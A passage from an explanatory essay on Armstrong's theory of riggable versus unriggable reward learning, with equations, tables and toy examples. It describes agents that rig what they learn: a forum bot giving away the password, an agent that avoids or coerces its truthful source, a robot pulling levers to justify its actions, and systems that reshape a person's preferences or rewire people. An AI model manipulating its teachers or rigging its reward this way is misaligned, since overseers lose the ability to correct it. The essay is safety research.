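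Armstrong had written that conservation would hold automatically if morality were "real and objective". A reader pointed out that, going by the pulsar example, morality would also have to be immutable, since next year's pulsars are as real as last year's. More exactly, the agent's actions must not be able to affect morality, because a fact that changes over time causes no trouble if the agent can't affect how it changes.

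A learning process that is safe for a weak agent may be riggable for a powerful one. *Reward function learning* compares telling an agent to look up what is right on a list it can only read with telling it to use a list it can also edit. Asking the programmer is like using the editable list, because the agent can influence what the programmer says. Armstrong warns that an agent that grows more powerful may become able to edit a list it could once only read, and that designers can easily miss this change.

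His example of a forum bot shows how small the change can be. The bot guards the secret parts of a forum, and its designers reward it for admitting users who have the right to enter. It checks for that right by testing whether users know the password. What a user knows affects what they type, which in turn affects what the bot concludes. The bot has no influence on what the user knows.

The designers then let the bot send users one fixed message asking them to type in the password. The message affects whether a user types anything, but it doesn't reveal the password, so the bot still can't influence who knows it. Finally, the designers let the bot send any message it likes. It can now tell every user the password, wait for them to type it in, and admit them. This adds a causal arrow from the bot's action to the user's knowledge, which the bot was supposed to find out.

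Suppose one user in ten knows the password at the start. If the bot only asks, the probability it assigns to a given user knowing the password is 0.1 on average, before and after the reply. If the bot plans to tell everyone the password, that probability is 1 throughout. The bot satisfies equation 4 under both policies, and its beliefs are true, because a user who has been told the password does know it. But telling everyone earns more reward, so the bot will choose that policy.

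A reader objected that knowing the password was a poor proxy for what the forum's owner wanted, which was to admit only authorised people. The bot could instead learn whether the owner has authorised a user, which is settled before the bot sends its message. The bot would then get no evidence from hearing a user repeat a password it had just supplied, so ordinary Bayesian reasoning would remove its reason to give the password away.

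An agent can have an incentive to manipulate even a careful method of finding out the truth. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It is instructed to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful, expects the red guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It can avoid having to accept the answer by stopping its investigation before it becomes sure. If it is powerful enough, it can instead take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

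Armstrong contrasts this with immediately asking one guard at random and accepting the answer, which he counts as proper learning. If the guard says "cake", then either the guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or the guard is lying and humans prefer death. The AI has ruled out the other two combinations, so it has learned something about a situation it did not bring about. It may still end up with the wrong reward function, because the guard it asked may be the liar.

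### Whether a Bayesian would ever manipulate its teacher

One critic of Armstrong's early posts argued that designers who took the usual Bayesian approach would never face this problem. They would treat a person's preferences as fixed before the agent acts, specify how the person's statements depend on those preferences, and let the agent infer the preferences from the statements. The agent would not treat a statement as evidence if it knew it had caused the statement, and would have no reason to cause the statement if it didn't know. The critic could not find an intermediate case in which a Bayesian agent would manipulate anyone, even if its model of people was badly wrong. The critic thought the problem could arise only if the designers dictated how the agent should update on each observation, or if their model made people's preferences depend on the agent's actions, and didn't expect designers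 to do either.

For an agent built this way, the argument is convincing, and it fits Armstrong's account of when rigging is possible. The two disagreed about whether anyone knew how to build such an agent. Armstrong replied that he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach proposed, and that most proposals for learning values broke the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the values it is learning.

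In his comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong explains why that assumption is hard to satisfy. When an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns about those preferences, but the person may also discover more about them or form new ones. Armstrong thinks people have to form new preferences in this way because their existing ones are messy, contradictory and incomplete. But this also gives the AI a chance to manipulate them, and he sees no clear line between manipulating people and helping them work out what they want.

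In the same discussion, a reader suggested that an AI should ask whichever questions would give it the most information, so that it would gain nothing from a question whose answer it could already predict. Armstrong replied that this was "the entire problem" if the designers had programmed asking a human as a way to endorse a course of action rather than to get information. The reader also proposed having the AI's estimates of human values obey conservation of expected evidence, so that it could never expect a series of questions to shift them on average. Armstrong answered that this was precisely his definition of unriggable, so the proposal assumed the property that designers need to find a way to secure.

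The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended the Bayesian approach again in 2020, in comments on Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. He was thinking of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI play a game with a shared reward function that only the human knows. Shah agreed that rigging could occur if one part of a system estimated the reward function by a fixed rule while another part, with more knowledge of the world, chose the actions. But he argued that if a single agent did both, and the reward function was fixed from the start, the agent's best policy would have to conserve expected evidence about that function, which rules out rigging. Armstrong responded with *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, then added a note saying he had misunderstood Shah's point. In the comments there, he agreed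 that rigging is impossible if the prior and the updates concern things that are truly beyond the AI's influence. But he warned that many riggable processes look like this, such as an AI that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on what the programmer says. Shah said he had never claimed that such games guarantee safety, since a bad prior or update rule could still lead to bad behaviour without any rigging.

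## The formal definition of unriggability

A riggable learning process can look just like ordinary Bayesian learning. Under the definition that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2020, a process is unriggable if every policy open to the agent leads, on average, to the same reward function. Whether a process meets this definition can be calculated from the process itself, the agent's prior over environments and the available policies.

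### Averaging reward functions

In the definition, the agent takes a fixed number $n$ of actions and receives an observation after each one. Actions and observations come from finite sets, so there are finitely many complete histories. A reward-learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ to each reward function $R$ given each complete history $h_n$.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that anything people would informally call a reward-learning process must at least supply these final probabilities. But designers could rewrite the probabilities that the lever-operated robot in *Reward function learning* gives for partial histories without changing anything the robot did. The 2020 definition therefore starts without such probabilities.

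The next step is to average the reward functions that $\rho$ assigns to a complete history, weighting each by its probability:

$$
e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_{R} P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R. \tag{6}
$$

This is an average of functions, and the result is another function. It makes sense because a reward function here is just a list of numbers, one for each complete history. Anyone can multiply such a list by a number, or add two lists entry by entry:

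$$
(\alpha R+\beta R')(h)=\alpha R(h)+\beta R'(h).
$$

The reward functions form a vector space. The child has four complete histories, so its banker function $R_B$ is the list (10, 10, 10, 10) and its doctor function $R_D$ is (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding half of each gives (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5). If one of a robot's reward functions counts cooked meals and another counts washed rooms, adding half of each gives a function that awards half a point for each meal and each room.

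The expression $e_\rho(h_n)$ denotes a scoring rule that can be applied to any history. The agent's actual reward is $e_\rho(h_n)(h_n)$, the score this rule assigns to the history that occurred. The history therefore both selects the rule and is scored by it. Unriggability limits the agent's influence over which rule is selected, but leaves it free to score as well as it can under that rule.

### The condition

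Let $h_m$ be any partial history, the first $m$ actions and observations, and let $\xi$ be the agent's prior. The process $\rho$ is unriggable for $\xi$ if, for every $h_m$,

$$
\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi. \tag{7}
$$

Here $P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)$ is the probability that an agent that has seen $h_m$ and follows $\pi$ will end up with the complete history $h_n$. The sum is the agent's expected final reward function. The process is riggable if two policies give different sums from at least one partial history.

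The policies in this comparison include those that react to what the agent sees. For example, suppose a robot sees a light, equally likely to be red or green, and then presses one of two buttons. When the light is red, the left button selects cooking and the right button selects washing. When it is green, the buttons swap. A robot that always presses the same button gets each reward function half the time, but one that presses left on red and right on green is certain to get cooking. From the partial history "red", the two buttons already lead to different reward functions, so equation 7 fails.

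Comparing all policies from the start would catch every such case. If two policies give different averages from some history the agent might reach, the agent can follow one policy up to that history and then either of the two. The averages from the start then differ too, by the difference at that history multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Checking each partial history is still useful because it shows designers where the agent can shift the average.

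In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) had already defined unriggability for a single event. They represent the event by an indicator, which gives each complete history the probability that the event happened in it. The event is unriggable if, starting from any history, the indicator's expected value does not depend on the policy.

Their example is a robot at the door of a concert venue. It can give an attendee a wristband marked "18 and over", refuse one, or check the attendee's ID first. Half the attendees are adults. If the robot doesn't check, a human checks one attendee in a hundred and corrects any mistake. Later, the robot serves drinks to people with wristbands. The probability that an attendee ends up with a wristband is 0.995 if the robot gives one to everybody, 0.005 if it refuses everybody, and 0.5 if it checks everybody's ID. The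 event "this attendee has a wristband" is therefore riggable. The event "this attendee is an adult" has probability 0.5 whatever the robot does, so it is unriggable.

Suppose designers use an event to choose between two different reward functions, $R_1$ if it happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. If the event's expected probability is $p$, the average reward function is $pR_1+(1-p)R_0$. This average changes whenever $p$ does, so equation 7 holds exactly when the event is unriggable. The 2020 definition extends this to any number of reward functions.

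### The child and three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definition by giving the child three different priors. The child asks one parent one question, so it has a choice only at the empty partial history. Designers therefore only need to compare asking the mother with asking the father.

| What the child believes | Average if it asks the mother | Average if it asks the father | Result |
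|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both careers are equally likely | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If the parents agree, only two environments are possible, one where both say "banker" and one where both say "doctor". Each has probability one half, so the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent.

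When all four pairs are equally likely, the mother says "banker" in two environments, each with probability one quarter. The father also says "banker" in two environments. Only one of them is the same, but the total is again one half. The choice of parent can change the answer that the child gets, yet it can't change the average. (This prior fails the stronger condition of uninfluenceability.)

In the last row, the child picks its average reward function by picking a parent.

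A child who tosses a coin to decide whom to ask gets the midpoint between the two averages. If the two averages are equal, the midpoint has the same value, so designers don't need to check random policies separately.

The learning rule, "adopt the answer you hear", is the same in all three rows. Only the child's beliefs differ, which is why the definition calls a process unriggable *for* a prior. The prior is the agent's own, and it may be wrong. A child that mistakenly thinks its parents agree sees no advantage in asking one rather than the other, even if a neighbour could tell it exactly how to become a banker. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that when the agent's model of the world differs from the truth, designers have to apply the paper's methods in the agent's model.

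### A general test for the parents' answers

The same calculation works for any prior. Write $p_{BD}$ for the probability that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and define $p_{BB}$, $p_{DB}$ and $p_{DD}$ in the same way, with the mother's answer first. A child that asks its mother hears "banker" with probability $p_{BB}+p_{BD}$. If it asks its father, the probability is $p_{BB}+p_{DB}$. The average reward functions are therefore

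$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mother:}\quad &(p_{BB}+p_{BD})R_B+(p_{DB}+p_{DD})R_D,\\
\text{father:}\quad &(p_{BB}+p_{DB})R_B+(p_{BD}+p_{DD})R_D.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the father's line from the mother's leaves

$$
(p_{BD}-p_{DB})(R_B-R_D). \tag{8}
$$

Since the banker and doctor functions differ, this is zero, and the process is unriggable, exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally probable ($p_{BD}=p_{DB}$). Armstrong states this test in a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, where he calls such a balance highly specific and unusual.

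Equation 8 no longer includes the cases where the parents agree. A child that is 90 per cent sure both parents would say "banker", and otherwise expects both to say "doctor", has an unriggable process even though it strongly expects to become a banker. The amount of disagreement doesn't matter either, as long as each parent is equally likely to be the one who says "banker" when they disagree. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the parents disagree half the time and the process is still unriggable.

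Even a small imbalance makes a process riggable. Let $p_{BB}=0.5$, $p_{BD}=0.2$, $p_{DB}=0.1$ and $p_{DD}=0.2$. The child then hears "banker" with probability 0.7 from its mother and 0.6 from its father. The average functions give 7.3 and 6.4 to every history, and the difference of 0.9 is 0.1 × (10 − 1), as equation 8 predicts. Armstrong and colleagues call such a difference an algebraic obstruction, which must be zero for a process to be unriggable. The definition treats differences of 0.9 and 9 alike, although the larger one gives the child more leverage. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggested that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other benefits, and he listed measuring and controlling it as a research topic.

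Equation 8 also assumes that the child must ask somebody. Suppose instead that it can stay silent and remain evenly split between the careers, and that it knows both parents would say "doctor". It still can't gain by choosing one parent over the other. But asking leads to $R_D$ and silence leads to $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$, so the option of silence makes the process riggable. The cake agent that foresaw its programmer's answer was in the same situation, which the paper's gridworld version of the career example also includes. The process would be unriggable again if a silent child also ended up with $R_D$, just as equation 2 required the cake agent to value cake before it asked.

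### A reward function at every step

When equation 7 holds, the sum has a single value for each partial history. Armstrong and colleagues use that value to extend $e_\rho$ from complete histories to partial ones:

$$
e_\rho(h_m,\xi)=\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)\quad\text{for any policy }\pi. \tag{9}
$$

An agent with an unriggable process therefore has a well-defined average reward function at every moment. The child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor" has no such average until it decides whom to ask, because equation 9 gives $R_B$ if it plans to ask its mother and $R_D$ if it plans to ask its father.

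Now suppose the agent has seen $h_m$, takes some action $a$ and then receives an observation $o$. Whatever $a$ is,

$$
\sum_o P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o,\xi)=e_\rho(h_m,\xi). \tag{10}
$$

To see why, take any policy that chooses $a$ after $h_m$, and group the complete histories it may lead to by their next observation $o$. By equation 9, the average reward function within each group is $e_\rho(h_m a o,\xi)$. Averaging these over the groups, weighted by their probabilities, gives the left side of equation 10. This is also the average over all the histories together, which is $e_\rho(h_m,\xi)$ by equation 9. The average reward function is thus a martingale under every action, so the agent can expect it to change but can't choose an action that moves it in a particular direction on average.

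The mother's desk is an example, if the child's correct career is whichever one its mother already favours. Searching the desk moves the child's probability for medicine from 0.5 to either 0.9 (with probability 0.2) or 0.4 (with probability 0.8). Its average reward function becomes $0.1R_B+0.9R_D$ or $0.6R_B+0.4R_D$, which give every history 1.9 and 6.4 respectively. The expected value is 0.2 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.5, the same as before the search and the same as if the child doesn't search.

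Conversely, if a process has an average reward function at every partial history and equation 10 holds for every action, then the process is unriggable, because no single step or sequence of steps can shift the average. Designers can therefore establish unriggability one action at a time, without listing whole policies. Armstrong and colleagues rely on this in an appendix, where they convert riggable processes into unriggable ones.

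Having a reward function at every step also helps an agent learn which actions are good. Many methods, such as Q-learning, update their estimate of an action's value soon after the agent takes it. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong warned that these early updates go wrong for his lever-operated robot. Ignoring the small penalty for each turn, cooking its pizzas is worth 1 under the cooking function and 0 under the washing function. If the robot cooks while it considers the two functions equally likely, it gets credit for one half. When it then pulls the lever for cooking, the same pizzas are worth 1, so the early credit was too low. The robot would have to wait until the end to value the action correctly.

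In the version where the robot's owner already wants either cooking or washing, the robot also gets a credit of 1/2 when it cooks. It may later learn from the owner that the pizzas were worth 1 or 0, with equal probability. The early credit is right on average, so step-by-step methods work.

### What the agent can still gain

An early post, *Rigged reward learning*, uses a graph to separate an agent's incentive to learn from its incentive to rig, which the post still calls "bias". For the cake agent, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to cake being correct. If it never learns more, the most it can expect is the larger of $p$ (from one cake) and $3(1-p)$ (from three deaths), which traces a curve as $p$ varies. If it learns the answer immediately and at no cost, it expects $p+3(1-p)$, which is a straight line above the curve.

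At $p=0.5$, the curve is at 1.5 and the line is at 2. The gap of 0.5 is the agent's incentive to learn. The agent would do even better if it could set $p$ to 0, where three deaths are worth the full 3. Unriggability prevents this by requiring the expected value of $p$ to stay at 0.5, although $p$ may still end up at 0 or 1. The most the agent can expect is therefore 2, the height of the line at $p=0.5$. Without this restriction, an agent free to choose $p$ would have something to gain unless the curve were flat.

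### Average functions and individual probabilities

Equation 2, Armstrong's 2015 condition, conserves the probability that each utility function is correct, while Equation 7 conserves only the average reward function. If no policy can change the expected probability of any reward function, no policy can change the average, but a policy can sometimes change the expected probabilities without changing the average.

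When there are only two candidate rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and they differ, conserving the expected reward also conserves their probabilities, because the mixture $pR_1+(1-p)R_2$ is different for every value of $p$. The child and the cake agent each have two candidates, so designers can calculate either the expected reward or the probabilities. If there is a third candidate that is a mixture of the other two, the probabilities can change while the expected reward stays the same.

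For example, let the reward function $R_1$ count cooked meals, let $R_2$ count washed rooms, and let $R_3=(R_1+R_2)/2$, which gives half a point for each meal and each room. A robot must go left or right. Going left gives it the reward function $R_3$ for certain, while going right gives it $R_1$ or $R_2$ with equal probability.

| | If the robot goes left | If the robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
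| Probability of $R_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of $R_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of $R_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward function | $(R_1+R_2)/2$ | $(R_1+R_2)/2$ |

The average is the same on both sides, so the process is unriggable, even though the robot decides whether $R_3$ has probability 1 or 0. Equation 2 can't hold because the current probability of $R_3$ can't equal both 1 and 0.

The argument for ignoring this difference is that it doesn't affect how an agent behaves. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, two processes with the same $e_\rho$ on every complete history give every policy the same value. A robot that is certain of $R_3$ will act exactly like one that is evenly split between $R_1$ and $R_2$ and can't learn any more. Under equation 7, going left is therefore equivalent to staying permanently undecided, while going right gives the robot an answer.

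Designers may still care about the difference. Suppose the robot has time for two jobs. If it goes left, it scores 1 whichever two jobs it does. If it goes right, it finds out which kind of job counts, does two of that kind and scores 2. It will go right, although this is certain to rule out $R_3$. That is harmless if $R_3$ only represented indecision, but not if $R_3$ was what the owner wanted.

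Averaging also makes the result depend on the units in which designers write their reward functions. If they double $R_3$, so that it gives a full point for each job, a robot that is certain of this function still ranks all its options the same way. But going left now leads to an average of $R_1+R_2$, while going right still leads to half of that, so the process becomes riggable. Equation 2 gives the same result before and after the doubling because it compares only probabilities.

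Armstrong didn't always draw this distinction. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* required the expected probability of each reward function to stay the same, and his informal explanation in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* also refers to the probability of a value. The definition published in 2020 requires its condition to hold "for all" $R$, although no individual $R$ appears in the expression that has to stay the same. The phrase may be left over from the earlier version.

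The two papers also condition on different things. Equation 3 conditions on any fact, whether or not the agent knows it yet, while equation 7 conditions on histories, which contain only what the agent has already done and seen. This matters for the agent that expects to hear "the moral value is the hard one". If it first learns that cake is easy and can then choose whether to ask, the process is riggable, because asking will give it the death function for certain and not asking will leave it evenly split.

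But in Armstrong's original case, the agent must decide whether to ask before it learns which option is easy. At that point, asking is equally likely to lead to the cake function or the death function, and not asking leaves the agent evenly split between the two. The averages match, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent still refuses to ask.

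## What an agent does when it can rig its learning

Unriggability limits what an agent's actions can do to its reward function. How an agent behaves without that limit depends on what it is trying to maximise. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it wants as much reward as possible according to the reward function it will have learned by the end. For an agent that has seen the partial history $h_m$ and follows the policy $\pi$, the expected amount is

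$$
V(h_m,\rho,\pi,\xi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n). \tag{11}
$$

The inner sum is the average score a complete history gets from the reward functions that $\rho$ assigns to it. The outer sum averages these scores over the complete histories the policy might produce.

*Value learners & wireheading* describes the same rule in a value learner that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. That agent weighs each possible future by the utility functions that would hold if it came about. In the paper's example, a drone brings you a sandwich, either at home or at work. The correct utility function depends on where you are, so the drone should update its utility function when it learns your location. This works well as long as the drone can't influence where you are. If your home were nearer and the drone could lure you there, the same rule would reward it for doing so.

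An agent can raise its value under Equation 11 either by scoring higher on a given reward function or by arranging to learn one that is easier to score highly on. The equation weights both kinds of gain equally.

### A certain loss

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small change to the career example. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Banking is still worth 10 and medicine 1, but asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

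| | If the child asks its mother | If the child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

If the child asks its mother, it will learn the banker function and get 9. If it asks its father, it will learn the doctor function and get 1. Under Equation 11, the child compares these two numbers, so it asks its mother. But asking the father scores one point more in both rows of the table, so the child knows beforehand that asking its mother will lose it a point, whichever career is right.

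Its gain of 8 from asking the mother splits into two parts:

$$
\underbrace{R_B(\text{mother})-R_D(\text{father})}_{9-1}
=\underbrace{R_B(\text{father})-R_D(\text{father})}_{10-1}
+\underbrace{R_B(\text{mother})-R_B(\text{father})}_{9-10}.
$$

The child gains 9 points because its reward comes from the banker function instead of the doctor function, and it loses 1 point because, under the banker function, asking its mother earns less than asking its father. It would still ask its mother if this loss were anything below 9. With a loss of 8.9, it would end up with 1.1 points under a reward function that gives 10 for asking its father.

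Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy $\pi'$ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy $\pi$, from some partial history, if

$$
R(h_n)>R(h'_n)
$$

for every complete history $h_n$ that $\pi$ might lead to, every $h'_n$ that $\pi'$ might lead to, and every reward function $R$ that the agent could learn. The worst result of $\pi$ must therefore beat the best result of $\pi'$, whichever reward function does the scoring. A policy that merely does worse on average, or worse under most of the reward functions, doesn't meet this definition.

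The designers wanted an agent that would pursue banking or medicine, depending on which was right. Asking the father is better for that purpose in either case, so the child's choice is a mistake by the designers' standard, even though it maximises equation 11.

### The robot that sets its own levers

Such a loss can occur without a special penalty. The lever-operated robot that Armstrong described in 2018 makes the same kind of sacrifice because moving takes time.

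The robot starts in a central square. Two uncooked pizzas lie in the square to the north and a mud splatter in the square to the south. The washing lever is one step to the west, and the cooking lever is two steps to the east. The cooking function gives half a point for each pizza, and the washing function gives half a point for cleaning up the mud. Both deduct 0.05 for every turn except the final one, when the robot switches itself off by driving into a wall. The last lever the robot visited sets its reward function. If it has visited neither, the reward is split evenly between the two functions.

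Under equation 11, the robot's best policy is to go north and cook, return to the centre, go east to the cooking lever, and switch itself off. It goes to the lever only to make the pizzas count in full, or, in Armstrong's word, to "justify" what it has already done.

| | Cook, visit the lever, stop | Cook, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the cooking function | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Score under the washing function | −0.20 | −0.05 |
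| Reward function the robot ends with | Cooking | An even mixture |
| Value under equation 11 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Stopping right after cooking is 0.15 better under both reward functions, but the robot goes to the lever because doing so raises its value from 0.45 to 0.80.

### Why Q-learning finds a different policy

Q-learning scores each step as it happens, so it credits the robot's cooking while the robot is still evenly split. It records 0.45 for going north, but that step is worth 0.95 if the robot later pulls the cooking lever. Walking to the lever afterwards brings three more deductions and no further reward, so the Q-learner doesn't learn to go there and misses the policy that equation 11 ranks highest.

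If the Q-learner also keeps track of which lever it last visited, it can, with enough practice, find a different way to exploit the levers. It goes to the cooking lever, comes back and cooks for a full point, then goes to the washing lever, comes back and washes for half a point. This takes nine turns and it loses 0.05 on each, so its total is 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. Armstrong called this kind of agent volatile because it keeps changing its reward function to suit the next job. A robot that ignored the levers could do both jobs with only three deductions, which would be 0.3 better under either reward function.

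Monte Carlo methods, which give actions credit only at the end of an episode, can learn the policy that equation 11 favours. Armstrong and colleagues could still use Q-learning for the riggable agents in their 2020 gridworld because the two reward functions differ only on the final step, and by then the agent has finished learning.

### Other ways of scoring the same history

An agent that judges everything by its final reward function has an incentive to change that function, so designers might prefer that it judge by a different one. Armstrong considered several alternatives and found problems with each.

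One idea is to keep the final reward function but count only future rewards. The robot starts with the same plan as before, which is to cook and then go to the cooking lever. But once it has cooked and returned to the centre, the pizzas no longer count, so it gains nothing by going to the cooking lever. It now prefers to choose washing and clean up the mud, which earns another 0.35. A robot that foresees this change of mind will try to prevent it. It cleans up the mud first, so that its later self has nothing to gain from washing, then goes to the cooking lever, and only then cooks. This earns 0.65 under the cooking function, compared with 0.80 for its original plan.

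Another idea is to judge future rewards by the agent's current reward function. To test it, Armstrong moved the levers into the rooms with the pizzas and the mud. The robot begins evenly split between the two jobs and plans to do both, which its mixed function scores at 0.6. But as soon as it enters the room with the pizzas, it becomes certain that cooking is correct, so it ignores the mud and switches itself off. Its original mixed function scores this outcome at only 0.45.

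Equation 11 avoids these conflicts between the agent and its later self because it always amounts to maximising the same fixed function of complete histories. The volatile agent's rule, which scores each step by the reward function at that step, also avoids them. But both rules reward an agent for pulling levers, so consistency alone doesn't protect the learning.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes a similar comparison for systems that can change what a person wants. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100 by his new ones. Scoring each showing by Bob's preferences at the time makes changing him worthwhile from the third showing. Scoring every showing by his final preferences makes it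 worthwhile from the first, because his original objection no longer counts. The paper says this second rule gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, and finds it similar to standard RLHF, where people judge a model's output after reading it, when flattery or a show of authority may already have won them over.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences also has a drawback. If he believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him believing them, even if he later changed his mind. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Such a rule would defeat the purpose of an agent that is supposed to learn its reward function.

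### When an agent never sacrifices reward

Armstrong and colleagues keep equation 11 and restrict the learning process instead. If the process is unriggable, a policy that maximises equation 11 never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy (their Proposition 6).

In the career example, the process becomes unriggable if all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent then leads to each reward function half the time, so the child can no longer make up for the penalty of 1 for asking its mother by choosing who will judge it. Its expected reward is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 if it asks its mother and (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 if it asks its father, so it asks its father.

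The proof generalises this reasoning. Suppose the best policy, $\pi^*$, sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy, $\pi$. Then every reward function $R$ has a threshold $g(R)$, such that every history from $\pi$ scores above it and every history from $\pi^*$ scores below it. In the career example, the threshold could be 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. The value of $\pi$ must be above the average threshold of the reward functions it leads to, and the value of $\pi^*$ must be below the average for the ones it leads to. If the two averages are equal, $\pi$ has the higher value, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

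If there are only two candidate reward functions, unriggability fixes the expected probability of each, so these averages are equal. But with more candidates, two policies can lead to the same average reward function and still have different pass marks. The proof doesn't account for this, and the proposition is false in some of these cases.

A robot presses a left or a right button, and then a light turns red or green with equal probability. The button and the colour together determine which of four reward functions the robot learns.

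| Reward function | The robot learns it after | Score for left, red | Score for left, green | Score for right, red | Score for right, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, red | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Left, green | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Right, red | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| D | Right, green | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The average of A and B gives the four histories scores of 5, 5, 2 and 2, and so does the average of C and D, so the process is unriggable. If the robot presses left, it gets 3 whatever the colour, because it always learns the function that gives the lower score to what happened. If it presses right, it always gets 4. It therefore presses right, although pressing left is certain to score more under all four functions. A and B have pass marks between 2 and 3, while C and D have pass marks between 4 and 5.

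This robot decides whether A and B or C and D are possible, which equation 2 would not allow. If no policy can change the expected probability of any individual reward function, the average pass marks must be equal, and the proof works for any number of candidates. Whether an agent accepts a guaranteed loss can therefore depend on whether its learning conserves the probability of each reward function or only the average function.

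### Every riggable process has a bad relabelling

According to Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. The replacement must preserve averages, so that an equal mixture of two functions becomes an equal mixture of their replacements.

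One half of this follows from Proposition 6. Relabelling can't make an unriggable process riggable, so where the proposition holds, no relabelling of an unriggable process leads to a sacrifice.

For the other half, Armstrong and colleagues construct a bad relabelling for any riggable process. They take the longest partial history at which the agent can still shift its average reward function. At that point, some action $a$ leads to an average $R_1$ and another action $a'$ leads to a different average $R_2$. No later action can shift the average, since otherwise this partial history would not be the longest.

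The relabelling then replaces every reward function with one that gives some number $x$ to all histories in which the agent reaches this point and takes $a$, $x+1$ to those in which it takes $a'$ there, and 0 to all others. Every replacement therefore scores $a'$ one point above $a$. Because $R_1$ and $R_2$ are different, the relabelling can set $x$ to 1 for $R_1$ and −1 for $R_2$.

If the agent takes $a$, it ends up on average with the replacement for $R_1$, which scores $a$ at 1. If it takes $a'$, it ends up with the replacement for $R_2$, which scores $a'$ at −1 + 1 = 0. Any other choice is also worth 0. The best policy is therefore to reach this point as often as possible and take $a$, even though every reward function the agent could learn gives $a'$ one more point than $a$.

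For the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the construction gives the following scores.

| | If the child asks its mother | If the child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the banker function | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for the doctor function | −1 | 0 |

The child compares 1 from its mother with 0 from its father and asks its mother, as it did when the numbers were 9 and 1.

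The construction has a slip. Armstrong and colleagues require a relabelling to be injective, meaning that it never turns two different reward functions into the same one, but this one does. The child's reward functions are lists of four numbers, while a single number, $x$, determines each replacement, so many different functions share a replacement. Adding a tiny multiple of the original reward function to each replacement fixes this, because almost any small multiple makes the relabelling injective. The agent's preference for $a$ and the advantage of $a'$ both have some margin, so a small enough addition won't reverse either.

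### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and colleagues write that any riggable process is "just one relabelling" away from sacrificing reward with certainty. Relabelling changes how much the agent's actions are worth, and the theorem guarantees only that some set of scores would produce the sacrifice, so a given riggable process may never lead to one. In the original career example, where asking the mother carries no penalty, the child rigs its learning but gives up no reward, because each reward function gives the same score whichever parent the child asks.

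A process can also be riggable by too little to change what the agent does. For example, the child who expects to hear "banker" with probability 0.7 from its mother and 0.6 from its father can gain only 0.9 points by rigging. If asking the mother again means losing 1 point, the child asks its father.

The theorem's relabelling changes this result by widening the gap between the two reward functions. For this child, the banker function's replacement gives 7 points for asking the mother and 8 for asking the father, while the doctor function's replacement gives −13 and −12. The functions are now 20 points apart instead of 9, so rigging gains 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and loses only 1. The child asks its mother, because the expected reward is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = 1 for asking her and 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0 for asking the father.

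Designers who accept a riggable learning process need to know how far the agent can shift the probabilities of the reward functions, how much reward it would give up to shift them, and how much the reward functions differ. That difference may be hard to know in advance if the agent is still learning which reward functions people have in mind.

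## Manipulation that unriggability still allows

An agent can do a great deal to its teachers without changing its average reward function. In 2016 Armstrong listed five things an agent might do if its values depended on how people answered a question. It could avoid asking, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that watches people, predicts their answer, and rewires them to give the opposite one.

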